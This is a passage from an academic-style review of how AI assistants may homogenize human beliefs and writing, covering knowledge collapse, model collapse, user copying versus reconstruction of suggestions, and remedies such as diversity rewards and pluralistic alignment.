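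Most of this is selection, since people favour a cheap source that passes on only common ideas, and nothing turns a rare idea into a common one. The step between generations is closer to reconstruction, because newcomers infer the range of possible ideas from the sample that reached them.

Two years later, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, gave a different reason why public knowledge might shrink. A doctor who works hard on a difficult case learns about that patient, but also something about the disease that other doctors can use. If an AI gives good advice about each patient, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and the shared knowledge that would have come from it never appears. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. In the model,

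1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + D

where X is the precision of shared knowledge now, X′ is its precision in the next period, E is what people's efforts add and D is how much the world changes. If X is 4 and D is 0.1, people have to add about 2.7 each period to stay level. If they add only 1, X falls to 3.3. Since advice about a patient is useless in this model without general medical knowledge, falling X makes effort even less worthwhile.

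Shared knowledge can vanish, but only if effort responds very strongly to its rewards. Near zero, a 1 per cent fall in the reward has to reduce effort by more than about 4 per cent. When effort is that responsive and the AI's advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge collapses however much people knew at the start. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this response for Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, and that the paper's assumption that AI can't create general knowledge is increasingly hard to defend. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge, and shared knowledge then falls to a low level instead of zero.

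Knowledge disappears in this model because people stop producing it, not because of how they pass it on, so neither selection nor reconstruction causes this result. The model also isn't really about homogenization, since everyone still gets advice tailored to their own case.

### Training models on model output

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when developers train models on earlier models' output. In an example that Peterson reproduces from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, the ninth generation of a small model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, retrained a very simple word-prediction model on its own output 12 times, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Only 20 per cent of the original variety of rare words survived.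 When each new training text included 10 per cent fresh human writing, 49 per cent survived, rising to 75 per cent with 30 per cent human writing and 86 per cent with half. Keeping all the earlier texts in the training data prevented the loss. The loss was due to drift, because a word expected to appear once in a sample has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing, and a model trained only on that sample can't bring it back. Selection increased the loss. When Le kept only the output that a model trained on other passages from the book rated as likely, 2 per cent of the variety survived.

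Human writing helps because it contains information the model has lost, so it matters where the writers got that information. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided. A detector would correctly classify the article as human, but its content would still be ChatGPT's answer. Le adds that people have little reason to find things out for themselves while the model is reliable. If asking is free and finding out uses up a fifth of the value of a right answer, people will keep switching to the model until it is right only 80 per cent of the time, at which point nobody is better off than they would be without it.

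### Substitutes, complements and competing groups

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) examine what happens in this kind of dilemma when people can use AI in different ways. Some people use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves. Others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result.

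The model extends Henrich's account of skill, where L is how far a typical learner falls short of the best person in the group and S is how much attempts vary. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both. In one comparison, complementary use cuts L by 20 per cent and S by 5 per cent, while substitution cuts both by half. Applied to the earlier example of 200 learners with an L of 5 and an S of 1, these cuts give:

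| How people use AI | Typical learner's skill, compared with the person copied | Change in skill per round if the whole group does this |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.4 lower | +0.9 |
| As a complement | 3.5 lower | +1.6 |
| As a substitute | 2.2 lower | +0.4 |

Within a group, people who substitute do best, so others copy their way of using AI until everyone substitutes. The group then improves more slowly than it would have without AI, because it produces fewer of the lucky successes that later learners build on. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, the substituting population was ahead at first, but the complementing population overtook it after 18 generations.

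Competition between groups can reverse the outcome. In one simulation, 1,000 people were divided into three groups, which started with no AI users, a few complement users and a few substitute users respectively. People learned skills only within their group, but they could copy a way of using AI from anyone, and were more likely to copy it from someone more skilled. When 85 per cent of the encounters in which people could copy AI use took place within the group, complementary use had time to benefit its group before spreading to the others. Without group boundaries, substitution took over. In another set of runs, complementary use prevailed only when more than 90 per cent of encounters were within the group.

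This model uses both processes, since learners alter what they learn and selection acts on the resulting variation, both in skills and in ways of using AI. The most important assumption is how much substitution reduces variation. If it cut S by 20 per cent instead of 50 in the example above, a group of substitute users would gain 2.2 per round, more than either of the others, and there would be no dilemma. Experiments on writing suggest that AI makes people's work more alike, but they don't measure how much substitution reduces variation in skills that build up over generations. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have cited Henrich's model much more often than they have tested it. In the model, the group boundaries protect variety in how well people do something, which doesn't necessarily mean variety in their beliefs.

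### Standard parts for new ideas

All these models assume that lost variety never returns unless someone replaces it from outside. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that standardized knowledge can lead to more novelty later. Most new ideas combine old ones, but specialists often can't combine ideas from different fields because they don't understand each other's vocabulary. If AI expresses everything in similar terms, ideas can travel more easily between fields. In a hypothetical example, a team working on Alzheimer's disease notices that its candidate drug shares a feature with a cancer treatment. Ghafouri's framework predicts that diversity will fall at first and recover as people make such combinations, but only if they treat AI output as raw material instead of a finished answer. The historical parallels include printing and interchangeable parts.

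The argument holds only if standardization leaves enough ideas to combine. Suppose two fields have ten ideas each, which makes 100 possible pairs, and people can understand both ideas in only a tenth of them. That gives 10 usable pairs. Now suppose a common language raises this share to half. If standardization also reduces each field to six ideas, there are 18 usable pairs. If it reduces each field to three, there are four or five.

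So the benefit depends on AI standardizing how people express ideas much more than it narrows the ideas themselves. Johnson, Duckworth and Green's work on college application essays suggests that AI does the reverse, making the wording more varied and the ideas more alike.

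## Whether users copy selectively or reconstruct what assistants say

Simulations depend on assumptions about what people do with an assistant's output. Peterson's simulated people choose the cheaper source and take whatever it offers, while those of Qiu and colleagues blend the AI's estimate with their own. Real users could do either. Convergence can arise when the assistant rewrites a draft toward its own attractor, when the user reconstructs what the assistant wrote, as people do when they retell a story, or when people choose which assistant to use and which of its suggestions to keep.

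Chains of models show that an assistant's rewriting can make texts more alike, but they can't show what users add. Users commonly accept suggestions without reading them, a habit that fits neither theory well. They copy the text faithfully, so they aren't reconstructing it, but they haven't preferred it to anything else, so they are hardly selecting it either. If thousands of people do this with one assistant, their texts become alike simply because they share a source. Any selection happened earlier, when users chose the assistant or when its developers' raters chose among its answers.

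### How much suggested text survives

In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) replayed the keystrokes from 1,447 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3. Writers later deleted 7.2 per cent of the characters they had accepted from the model and 9.6 per cent of their own.

Programmers kept much less of what they accepted than writers did. They left only 13.7 per cent of accepted completions intact and discarded 62.2 per cent. Davalos and Zhang suggest that testing may explain the difference, since running faulty code exposes the problem and there is no similar test for a dull sentence. But the two groups also had different tasks and received suggestions of different lengths. The high survival rate of the writers' suggestions doesn't prove that the writers were careless, because they had chosen these short suggestions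 and typically paused for almost three seconds after accepting one.

Those figures leave out the suggestions people turned down. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), people writing emails took and kept a phrase from only 14.8 per cent of the lists of suggestions they saw. Rejecting most suggestions and keeping the rest nearly word for word is close to the selectionist's standard case. Fit seems to matter too. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), people replying to messages accepted 60.5 per cent of suggestions when they had highlighted the passage they wanted to answer, and 36.7 per cent when they hadn't.

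Selection can also be very weak. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had students write a data analysis proposal and gave each student eight revision suggestions from GPT-4.1, four of them sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion, for example, cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. Students who simply accepted or rejected each suggestion accepted 81 per cent of the sound ones and 65 per cent of the flawed ones. Thirty-one per cent of these students accepted all eight, typically in under a minute.

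The students began with equal numbers of sound and flawed suggestions, so at these rates about 45 per cent of what they accepted was flawed, only slightly better than the 50 per cent they were offered. When Tao and colleagues made other students justify each decision in writing, acceptance of flawed suggestions fell to 41 per cent, and the flawed share of accepted suggestions fell to about 32 per cent. Many of the justifications were empty ("it's reasonable"), but having to write them still made students more selective.

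When an assistant writes a whole draft, users keep anywhere from almost all of it to almost none. In a security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks, an AI system drafted the report that closes each case. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that analysts used 35 of 108 drafts verbatim and wrote 10 reports from scratch. When they edited the rest, they most often removed the recommended action and left the analysis unchanged. In *Product vs. Process* (2025), 39 compositions by students learning English were on average 83.7 per cent AI text, with a median of five edits in the student's own words.

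At the other extreme, *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a professional who worked from an AI draft of a long form with technical and pricing questions. The professional kept only 7.9 per cent of the AI's answer text, mostly in technical descriptions, and none of the pricing answers. This is one document, but it shows that a person with information the model lacks may rewrite nearly all of its draft.

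People are also more likely to copy a suggestion, rather than rebuild it, when the text is polished. In *Ai.llude* (2024), writers kept an average of 60 per cent of the text of fluent suggestions, but only 16 per cent of the text of suggestions that the researchers had deliberately left unfinished.

### What people rebuild and what they remember

Text that a person typed can still carry an assistant's ideas. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions in which Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media, most of them with a slanted assistant. Writers with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, made a writer's odds of covering that topic about 4 times as high. In the text that people wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65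 times as high. That would raise the share of writers covering a topic in their own words from, for example, 20 per cent to about 29 per cent.

Some of this association may run the other way, because the assistant continued what people had already begun to write, so someone writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues don't call their evidence strictly causal, but their interviews with 19 people who had just written with the same kind of assistant make influence plausible. People described stopping to think, seeing a suggestion and judging it instead of finishing their own thought. Many then reworded what they had accepted but kept its framing. As one put it, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." The assistant could even shape what people wrote when they disagreed with it, because they answered points they would not otherwise have raised.

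This is reconstruction, but it may not be convergent, since personal anecdotes would tend to pull people's versions apart.

People who rebuild an AI's idea also tend to forget where it came from. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people for short ideas about problems such as plastic in the ocean, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants looked at the sentences and said whether each underlying idea had been their own:

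| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% |

When people had put an AI idea into their own words, they mostly claimed it as their own, so they identified its source correctly less often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Zindulka and colleagues tested memory for the source of an idea, not its content, so their results can't show how ideas change in retelling. But the results suggest that people's own reports will understate how much they have taken from an assistant.

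People are also worse at retelling what they learned from an AI summary than what they learned from a web search. According to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), seven experiments with 10,462 participants support the claim that AI summaries leave people with shallower knowledge than a web search does, even when the core facts are the same. In one of the experiments, 1,501 evaluators read advice written by people who had used either an LLM or a web search. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that the evaluators were less willing to adopt advice from people who had used an LLM, though they didn't know which tool the writer had used. Later readers could therefore slow the spread of what people learn from assistants by being selective about what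 they adopt.

### Trust, prestige and the choice of assistant

If trust in AI works like prestige, people should copy an assistant because of its standing, whatever it writes. Some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed came close to doing this. One took the vocabulary of the suggestions as a sign that an expert on social media had written them, and two gradually stopped reading suggestions to the end before accepting them. But they inferred the assistant's expertise from its prose, whereas prestige in the usual sense is inferred from whom others defer to.

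Other evidence suggests that the content of a text influences how much of it people keep. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants edited scientific abstracts, some of them written by AI. They edited less when they found an abstract readable, but their trust in AI and familiarity with it had little influence on how much they edited. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that matching suggestions to a writer's own style raised the share of AI text in final drafts by about five percentage points. This preference for suggestions in one's own style would help keep people's writing different if assistants catered to it.

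Acerbi (2025), in *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction*, describes people as wary social learners who sometimes discard useful information from others. The students who accepted fictitious references don't fit this description well, although they had little at stake. A direct test of prestige would show people identical text labelled as coming from, for example, a famous assistant, an obscure one or a classmate. DiGiuseppe and Robison did something similar when they told people that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party. This made ChatGPT less persuasive, so reputation evidently has some effect.

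The choice of assistant matters only as far as assistants differ. The chance that two random users have the same assistant is the sum of the squared market shares. With invented shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, it is

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42

Suppose two answers to the same request have a similarity of 0.85 if they come from the same model and 0.77 if they come from different models, roughly what Jiang and colleagues measured. The average similarity between two users' answers is then 0.80. Four equally popular assistants would lower it only to 0.79, while a monopoly would raise it to 0.85. Market concentration therefore has little effect on the similarity of single answers until nearly everyone uses one company's assistant. It could matter more in long conversations, where each model drifts toward its own characteristic responses.

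### Machine culture

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) offers a wider framework for these effects, dividing the influence of AI into variation (which cultural variants exist), transmission (how people pass them on) and selection. Its co-authors include Acerbi and Henrich, who come from opposite sides of the older dispute.

Their best example of variation is the board game Go. The quality of professional players' decisions hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's moves, but they also began to play moves that differed from both AlphaGo's and those of earlier human players. So people can rework what they learn from a machine into something new, at least in a game where they can see whether it works.

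Brinkmann and colleagues say that LLMs, in transmitting culture, could preserve knowledge that people would otherwise lose, but could also erode the culture of communities with little training data when they edit those communities' texts. Biases tend to grow stronger with repeated transmission. But if machines and people have different biases, a society containing both might keep a wider range of cultural variants than either would alone.

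Recommendation systems select what people see, people select among machines, and raters select among a model's answers during training. Brinkmann and colleagues compare this training to a class in which students propose solutions and teachers pick the best. They also describe two opposite dangers. Market power might leave only a few similar models, which would reduce cultural diversity, or personalised models might confirm each user's views until people no longer share an understanding of the world.

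Brinkmann and colleagues' framework of variation, transmission and selection is better for finding effects than for comparing them. An assistant's rewrite of an essay falls under all three headings because it creates a new variant, transmits the writer's ideas and reflects raters' earlier choices. Brinkmann and colleagues themselves say that the three properties need not come from separate mental processes. Testing whether users copy selectively or reconstruct what assistants say requires predictions on which the two accounts differ.

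### Four tests

The models of cultural change suggest four such tests. Applying them to AI use requires inference, because researchers ran the relevant experiments to answer other questions.

If users reconstruct what assistants say, texts far from the model's norm should change most, and they often do. Autocomplete changed Indian writers' style more than Americans', and AI rewriting increased perceived confidence most for writers who had seemed least sure. Part of that increase would appear even without a pull toward the model's norm, because a writer whom raters happen to judge unusually unsure will tend to get a more typical rating next time.

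A bigger difficulty is that plain copying can produce the same pattern. Suppose that someone writes at 90 on a 100-point scale of formality and replaces 30 per cent of their text with sentences from an assistant that writes at 50. The average for the whole text becomes

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78

The pull equation gives this answer with a strength of 0.3, even though nobody has reconstructed anything. Researchers therefore have to look separately at the sentences people write themselves. Padmakumar and He found that these sentences were about as varied as those in unaided essays, which suggests that the assistant's wording enters mainly by copying. Bhat and colleagues found the assistant's topics in the sentences people wrote themselves, which suggests that people reconstruct its ideas. Researchers still need to measure both variety and topics for the same writers, with records of the first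 draft, the assistant's text and the final version.

When models are linked in chains, different starting points often lead to the same result in at least some respects, though the result differs from model to model. Light editing may be an exception. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that AI editing leaves no uniform pattern of style, although "notably" was 27 times as frequent in the edited texts as in human writing.

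The evidence on users is partial. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. If ten conversations each narrowed the remaining gap by a fifth and the effects lasted, only about 11 per cent of it would be left. But effects on opinion usually fade, and Hewitt and colleagues found no fall in the overall spread of opinion.

Users could also converge through selection, if they all picked the best of the same few suggestions. Agreement on something that no assistant had offered would be better evidence of reconstruction. An experiment could start several chains of people with different AI answers to the same question and have each person explain the answer from memory to the next. People would be reconstructing in a shared direction if every chain dropped the same caveats or added the same example, and copying if each chain kept the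 peculiarities of its first answer.

If people select from what assistants say, the number of users or of variants should matter. Buschek and colleagues found that people accepted a phrase from 10 per cent of lists when each list held one suggestion, 15 per cent with three and 19 per cent with six. People also seemed to modify accepted phrases less when they had more to choose from, as one would expect if they could find a good fit instead of making one. Yet Doshi and Hauser's writers produced about equally similar stories whether they had one idea or five to choose from, perhaps because a single model's ideas are so alike.

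The effect of the number of users is harder to test. When each person consults an assistant alone, adding more users gives that person nothing new to copy. The number of users could matter where people see one another's results, or where developers train a model on many users' ratings. An experiment would have to vary group size and whether members can see one another's work.

If an assistant is only a factor of attraction in people's surroundings, its effect should end when they stop using it, but if they have learned something from it, some of the effect should remain. Liu and colleagues' follow-up provides only weak evidence that homogenization persists, and most of the opinion shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded months later. However, the podcast data suggest that some words entered ordinary speech.

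Researchers can't distinguish copying from reconstruction by persistence alone, because people can remember an exact phrase or their own version of an idea. They would have to compare what people say months later with what the assistant told them and with what other users say. They couldn't rely on asking people which ideas came from AI, because participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study remembered this poorly.

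### Attractors with choices between them

The two accounts can both be right about different steps. Assistants may create attractors, while users select between those attractors by choosing among assistants. Lewens combines the two accounts in a similar way, and this combination supplies the several strong attractors that Henrich and Boyd's argument for weak selection requires.

Suppose that two assistants pull every email all the way to their own level of formality, one to 30 and the other to 70. If a share p of people use one of them, the variance among all emails is

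p(1 − p) × 40²

which is 400 when the users split evenly, 144 when they split 90 to 10, and 0 when everyone uses the same assistant. Choices between assistants then decide how much variety survives. But if the attractors lie at 48 and 52, the variance is at most 4, and it hardly matters what people choose. Patel and colleagues' finding that newer models' answers are growing more alike would, if it continued, move the real case toward this one.

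Developers can move the attractors. *Six misconceptions about large language models* argues that bland output isn't mathematically inevitable and usually reflects product choices, such as using settings that favour the most likely words and giving every user the same hidden instructions. Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that the problem has more fundamental causes than settings. Either way, a company that made its assistant more distinctive would find out whether users want that, and the users' choices would be a form of selection.

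The case for reconstruction alone is strongest for content and opinion. Models moved student essays beyond the range of the students' own drafts, and assistants shifted the opinions of people who accepted none of their suggestions. But the models did most of the transforming that researchers have observed, and there is little evidence that people all change what an assistant told them in the same direction when they retell it.

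The case for selective copying alone rests on how people respond to suggestions as they write. In the experiments with short suggestions, users rejected many, kept nearly all of the text they accepted, and accepted more often when they had more options. On this account, the model's tendencies only determine which suggestions users can choose from. But selective copying also requires users to prefer some variants over others, and the students who accepted two-thirds of the deliberately flawed suggestions showed little such preference.

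## How to preserve diversity of belief under each account

A remedy that keeps beliefs varied when people copy selectively may not work when they or their assistants reconstruct beliefs. Not all variety is worth keeping, though. If half of a population wrongly believes that a poisonous mushroom is safe, everyone gains when that half changes its mind. Which kinds of diversity to protect depends on why we want diversity of belief.

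### Why disagreement can be useful

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of disagreement in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who silence an opinion lose something whether or not it is true. If it is true, they lose the chance to correct an error, and if it is partly true, they lose the part that is true. Even if it is completely false, people who never have to defend the true view against it tend to forget the reasons for that view, and eventually what it means.

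AI assistants don't silence anyone, but people can't use an opinion they never come across to correct their errors. Mill feared this as well as silencing. He complained that people increasingly read, heard and saw the same things, and he wanted them to try different "experiments of living" so that others could see which ones worked.

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) argued formally that varied groups solve problems better. In their simulation, solvers look for a high value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever one is higher, and stops when none of its steps helps. In a team, each member starts where the last one got stuck. A team of the ten best individual solvers averaged about 92.6, while a team of ten random solvers averaged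 about 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that a theorem Hong and Page published with the simulation assumes most of what it concludes, and that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness more than those of diversity. Patrick Grim and colleagues later pointed out that the values on the circle are random, so a solver who does well on one circle has no advantage on the next, and the "best" team has no real expertise. When they gave neighbouring points similar values, skill carried over from one problem to another and teams of the best solvers could win. Hong and Page's result is therefore a good reason to want diversity on questions where nobody has reliable expertise, but a much weaker one on questions such as the safe dose of a common drug.

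### When agreement is a gain

Mill accepted that agreement on the truth is progress. He expected more doctrines to become undisputed as humanity improved, and regretted only that people would lose the understanding that comes from defending them.

Whether sameness is desirable also depends on the question. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests to AI models into eight types. Everyone who asks which Spanish-speaking country is the largest should get the same answer. A maths problem also has one answer, but people can reach it by different methods, and a request for advice allows different answers. When the researchers simply told models to be diverse, the models gave an average of about two different answers to questions with only one correct answer.

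People can agree on a conclusion and still differ in how they reached it, which helps if the conclusion turns out to be wrong. Suppose ten people each use a different source, every source is right 90 per cent of the time, and the sources make their mistakes independently. The chance that most of the ten are wrong about a question is about 1 in 7,000. If they all use the same source, with the same accuracy, it is 1 in 10. The average person is right equally often in both cases, but when everyone shares a source, they are all wrong at once, and nobody is left with a different answer that might reveal the mistake.

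The argument that convergence is a gain is weakest for values. People disagree about whether questions of value have true answers, and the values AI models express cluster in a region where well under half of people's values fall. If users moved toward that region, that would not show they had learned anything.

### What the two accounts recommend

Under selection, people may end up alike because there are few variants to choose from, because one assistant supplies most of them, or because everyone judges them by the same cues, such as polish. It should therefore help to widen the range of suggestions, limit the dominance of a few assistants and give people reasons to prefer something unusual. Zhong and colleagues' simulation suggests that boundaries between groups can also help.

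Under reconstruction, giving each person more sources can reduce variety across the population. In the earlier example of two assistants that pull emails to formality levels of 30 and 70, the variance was 400 when users split evenly between them. If everyone consults both assistants and blends their advice equally, all the emails settle at 50 and the variance falls to zero. People who selected one suggestion would preserve more variety, because those with different tastes could each take the one that suited them.

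Adding more assistants also adds little variety if their attractors are close together. In that case, preserving diversity requires attractors that differ between people or communities. Developers could create these differences through training data or rewards, and communities could create them by using their own models. People could also work without an assistant on the tasks where its pull does the most harm.

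### More assistants and more models

Kumar and colleagues tested whether two assistants are better than one. Their analysis covers 247 people who each wrote a short argumentative essay and a short creative one. Some had no AI, some had either Claude or ChatGPT, and some had both, with different roles. For an argumentative essay, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The researchers had a model extract the main points of each essay and measured how similar these points were across writers:

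| Assistance | Average similarity of ideas across writers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| Two specialised assistants | 0.737 |
| One general assistant | 0.748 |

Writers with one assistant were more alike than those with none (p = 0.033). Those with two were about as varied as people writing alone, but the difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065). AI help raised essay quality by 0.33 points on a five-point scale with one assistant and 0.23 with two, but the two gains did not differ significantly. Writers with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

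People in the one-assistant group were randomly assigned Claude or ChatGPT, so the group resembles a market that two companies share. Its ideas were still more uniform than those of people writing alone, so splitting users between companies did not fully protect variety. If the second assistant did help, the reason may have been the assistants' distinct roles rather than their number. An experiment that gave two assistants the same role would separate these explanations.

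Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, compared a single AI model with a mixture of five models with varied personas. People wrote short stories or proposed hypotheses, such as why stars might be disappearing from the sky. In some versions the AI supplied ideas and the person wrote, while in others the AI wrote all or part of the text. The mixture increased variety across users in most versions. Any loss of quality or added effort depended on the task and on how people worked with the AI. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, and since different companies' models give similar answers, the personas may explain much of the increase in variety.

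They also derived how variety depends on the share of people who use AI, which they call x. The average difference between two people's work is

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

where H is the average difference between two unaided pieces, A is the difference between two assisted ones, and B is the difference between one of each. With invented values of H = 0.60, A = 0.55 and B = 0.70, the average is 0.60 if nobody uses AI, 0.64 if half do and 0.55 if everyone does. Some of the curves in the experiment also peaked at partial adoption. An assistant can therefore add variety while it is new and reduce it once everyone has it. However, Nguyen and colleagues calculated these curves by mixing work from separate groups. In real life, the people who avoid AI might differ from those who use it.

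They predicted variety under arrangements left out of the fitting from three facts about the AI: how varied its own answers are, how far those answers are from people's unaided work, and how strongly the AI influences the finished text. The prediction error was 0.016, roughly half the 0.031 error when using adoption alone. The three facts correspond closely to how widely texts spread around an attractor, where the attractor lies and how strong it is, so attraction theory identifies much of what a designer would need to know.

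### Rewarding people for being different

Changing people's incentives also works to some extent. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* reports two randomised trials. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. In each trial, half the participants could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality.

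Among people writing pitches with AI, those rewarded for originality produced more varied work on six of the seven embedding measures. In the smaller story experiment, the work was also more varied on most measures, but the differences were not significant. In both experiments, even with the originality bonus, people using AI mostly produced less varied work than people writing alone. Texts written for the bonus also scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

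In the pitch experiment, people rewarded for originality still used the AI but kept less of its text. A typical participant took 67 per cent of the final text from the AI when rewarded for originality and 87 per cent when rewarded for quality. Selection theory would predict this, since people became choosier when originality was rewarded. But much of the added variety seems to have come from their own editing, so the bonus may have worked partly by making them reconstruct more of the text in their own ways.

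The two bonuses also differed in how many people could win them. The originality bonus went to at most the most original quarter of participants, while anyone who met the standard could win the quality bonus. Competition may therefore explain part of the effect. Someone forming an opinion about taxes gains little from being original, so rewarding originality suits creative work better than beliefs.

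### Rewarding models for being different

Developers can apply similar incentives to the models. Reinforcement learning usually strengthens whichever answers score highest for quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much the answer differs from the model's other answers to the same request.

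Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so the method multiplies its quality score by 2/3. The remaining jokes differ from all the others and keep their full scores. A "bug" joke with a quality score of 0.8 therefore gets a reward of 0.53, which is less than the reward for a different joke that scores 0.6.

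The team trained two Llama models and counted how many meaningfully different answers each gave to the same request:

| Model | Before this training | Trained for quality only | Trained with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (8 billion parameters) | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Larger (70 billion parameters) | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |

The larger model was asked to recommend one shop for a leather wallet. Its answer was originally Amazon all four times, but after DARLING training its four answers were Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy. Quality also rose on most tests. With DARLING, the smaller model's answers beat a reference model's 55 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent after training for quality only. Its score on a set of hard prompts was slightly lower, at 31.1 instead of 33.9, though the margins of error overlap.

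The team measured these gains within each model's own answers and did not test users. The program that judged differences during training learned from the same human labels as the one used in the final test, so the test may overstate the method's benefits. The results also depend on what the reward counts as different. When the team rewarded unusual strings of four words instead of different meanings, the smaller model gave only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics, that reward led models to add text in another language or remarks about how hard the problem was.

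Still, DARLING is encouraging for the reconstruction account. The larger model gave more varied answers after DARLING than before it, so a reward can weaken tendencies that a model already has. Changing the reward may therefore help even though Fortier and colleagues found that much of the similarity in a model's answers is there before training with rewards begins.

Prompting a model for variety takes fewer resources than retraining it. Jain and colleagues had five models identify the type of each of 344 requests and then vary the feature that matters for that type, such as the plot and tone of a story or the method of solving a problem. For open-ended requests, this produced more answers that differed meaningfully than a general request for diversity did, and the best commercial models still gave one answer to questions with one correct answer. Variety seemed to reduce quality a lot when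 the researchers used general measures of both, but very little when they judged each answer by criteria suited to the task. Elaborate prompting is not always necessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling, a popular technique for getting varied answers, did no better than asking a model to list all the answers it could.

Variety within a model's answers makes a population more diverse only if different users get different answers. A model may give everyone who asks for five gift ideas the same five, and they may all pick the same favourite. DARLING avoids this in principle because it varies the answers to separate requests, so two people who ask the same question are less likely to get the same answer.

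### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means building models that can represent a range of human values and perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three forms. Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable views on a question. Steerable pluralism means taking the perspective of a particular user or group. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer about as often as people in a given population do.

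These models would affect users very differently. Suppose 60 per cent of a population supports a policy. An Overton model presents both sides to everyone. A steerable model gives supporters and opponents answers that reflect their own values. A distributional model gives 60 per cent of users answers that favour the policy and the rest answers that oppose it, whatever those users already think.

Steering could preserve differences between groups but make people within a group more alike if the model stereotypes them. Distributional answers could preserve the overall balance of opinion while changing individuals' views at random. An Overton answer at least lets people discover views they had not considered. Mill would probably have called it second best, because he thought people should hear opinions from those who actually believe them.

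Covering the range of views (Overton pluralism) is easy to confuse with matching how common each view is (distributional pluralism). *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reclassifies one study from distributional to Overton because the study checked whether views appeared, not how often.

Modular Pluralism collects answers from several models that represent different communities and has another model merge them. Merging is risky under the reconstruction account because every community's view passes through one model, and models that repeatedly summarised a description of three views lost most of them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids merging by training a single small model to give several views directly, but everyone's answers then depend on which views that model presents as reasonable.

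*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) compares Modular Pluralism with a newer method that uses personas. The newer method raised a score for covering relevant values from 22.2 to 30.0, and accuracy in taking a requested perspective from 34.5 to 37.7 per cent. It also reduced the distance between the model's answers and people's survey answers from 0.56 to 0.38, where 0 means identical. These scores describe what models write, so they can't show whether users' beliefs stay more varied. They also measure how well an answer fits a target, not how useful it is.

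### Different data and different judges

A model can hardly represent a community well if its training data includes little of that community's writing. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes proposals from Yalda Daryani and colleagues, including Sourati, who find that models tend to reflect Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male perspectives. They want developers to train models on more material from other languages and traditions, use culturally varied examples in the later stages of training, and consult experts who work with the communities concerned.

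Daryani and colleagues also recommend that companies have raters judge answers by several standards. Companies already employ raters in many countries, but train them to apply the same Western criteria. On the reconstruction account, hiring more varied raters would then do little, because they would still reward the same kind of answer.

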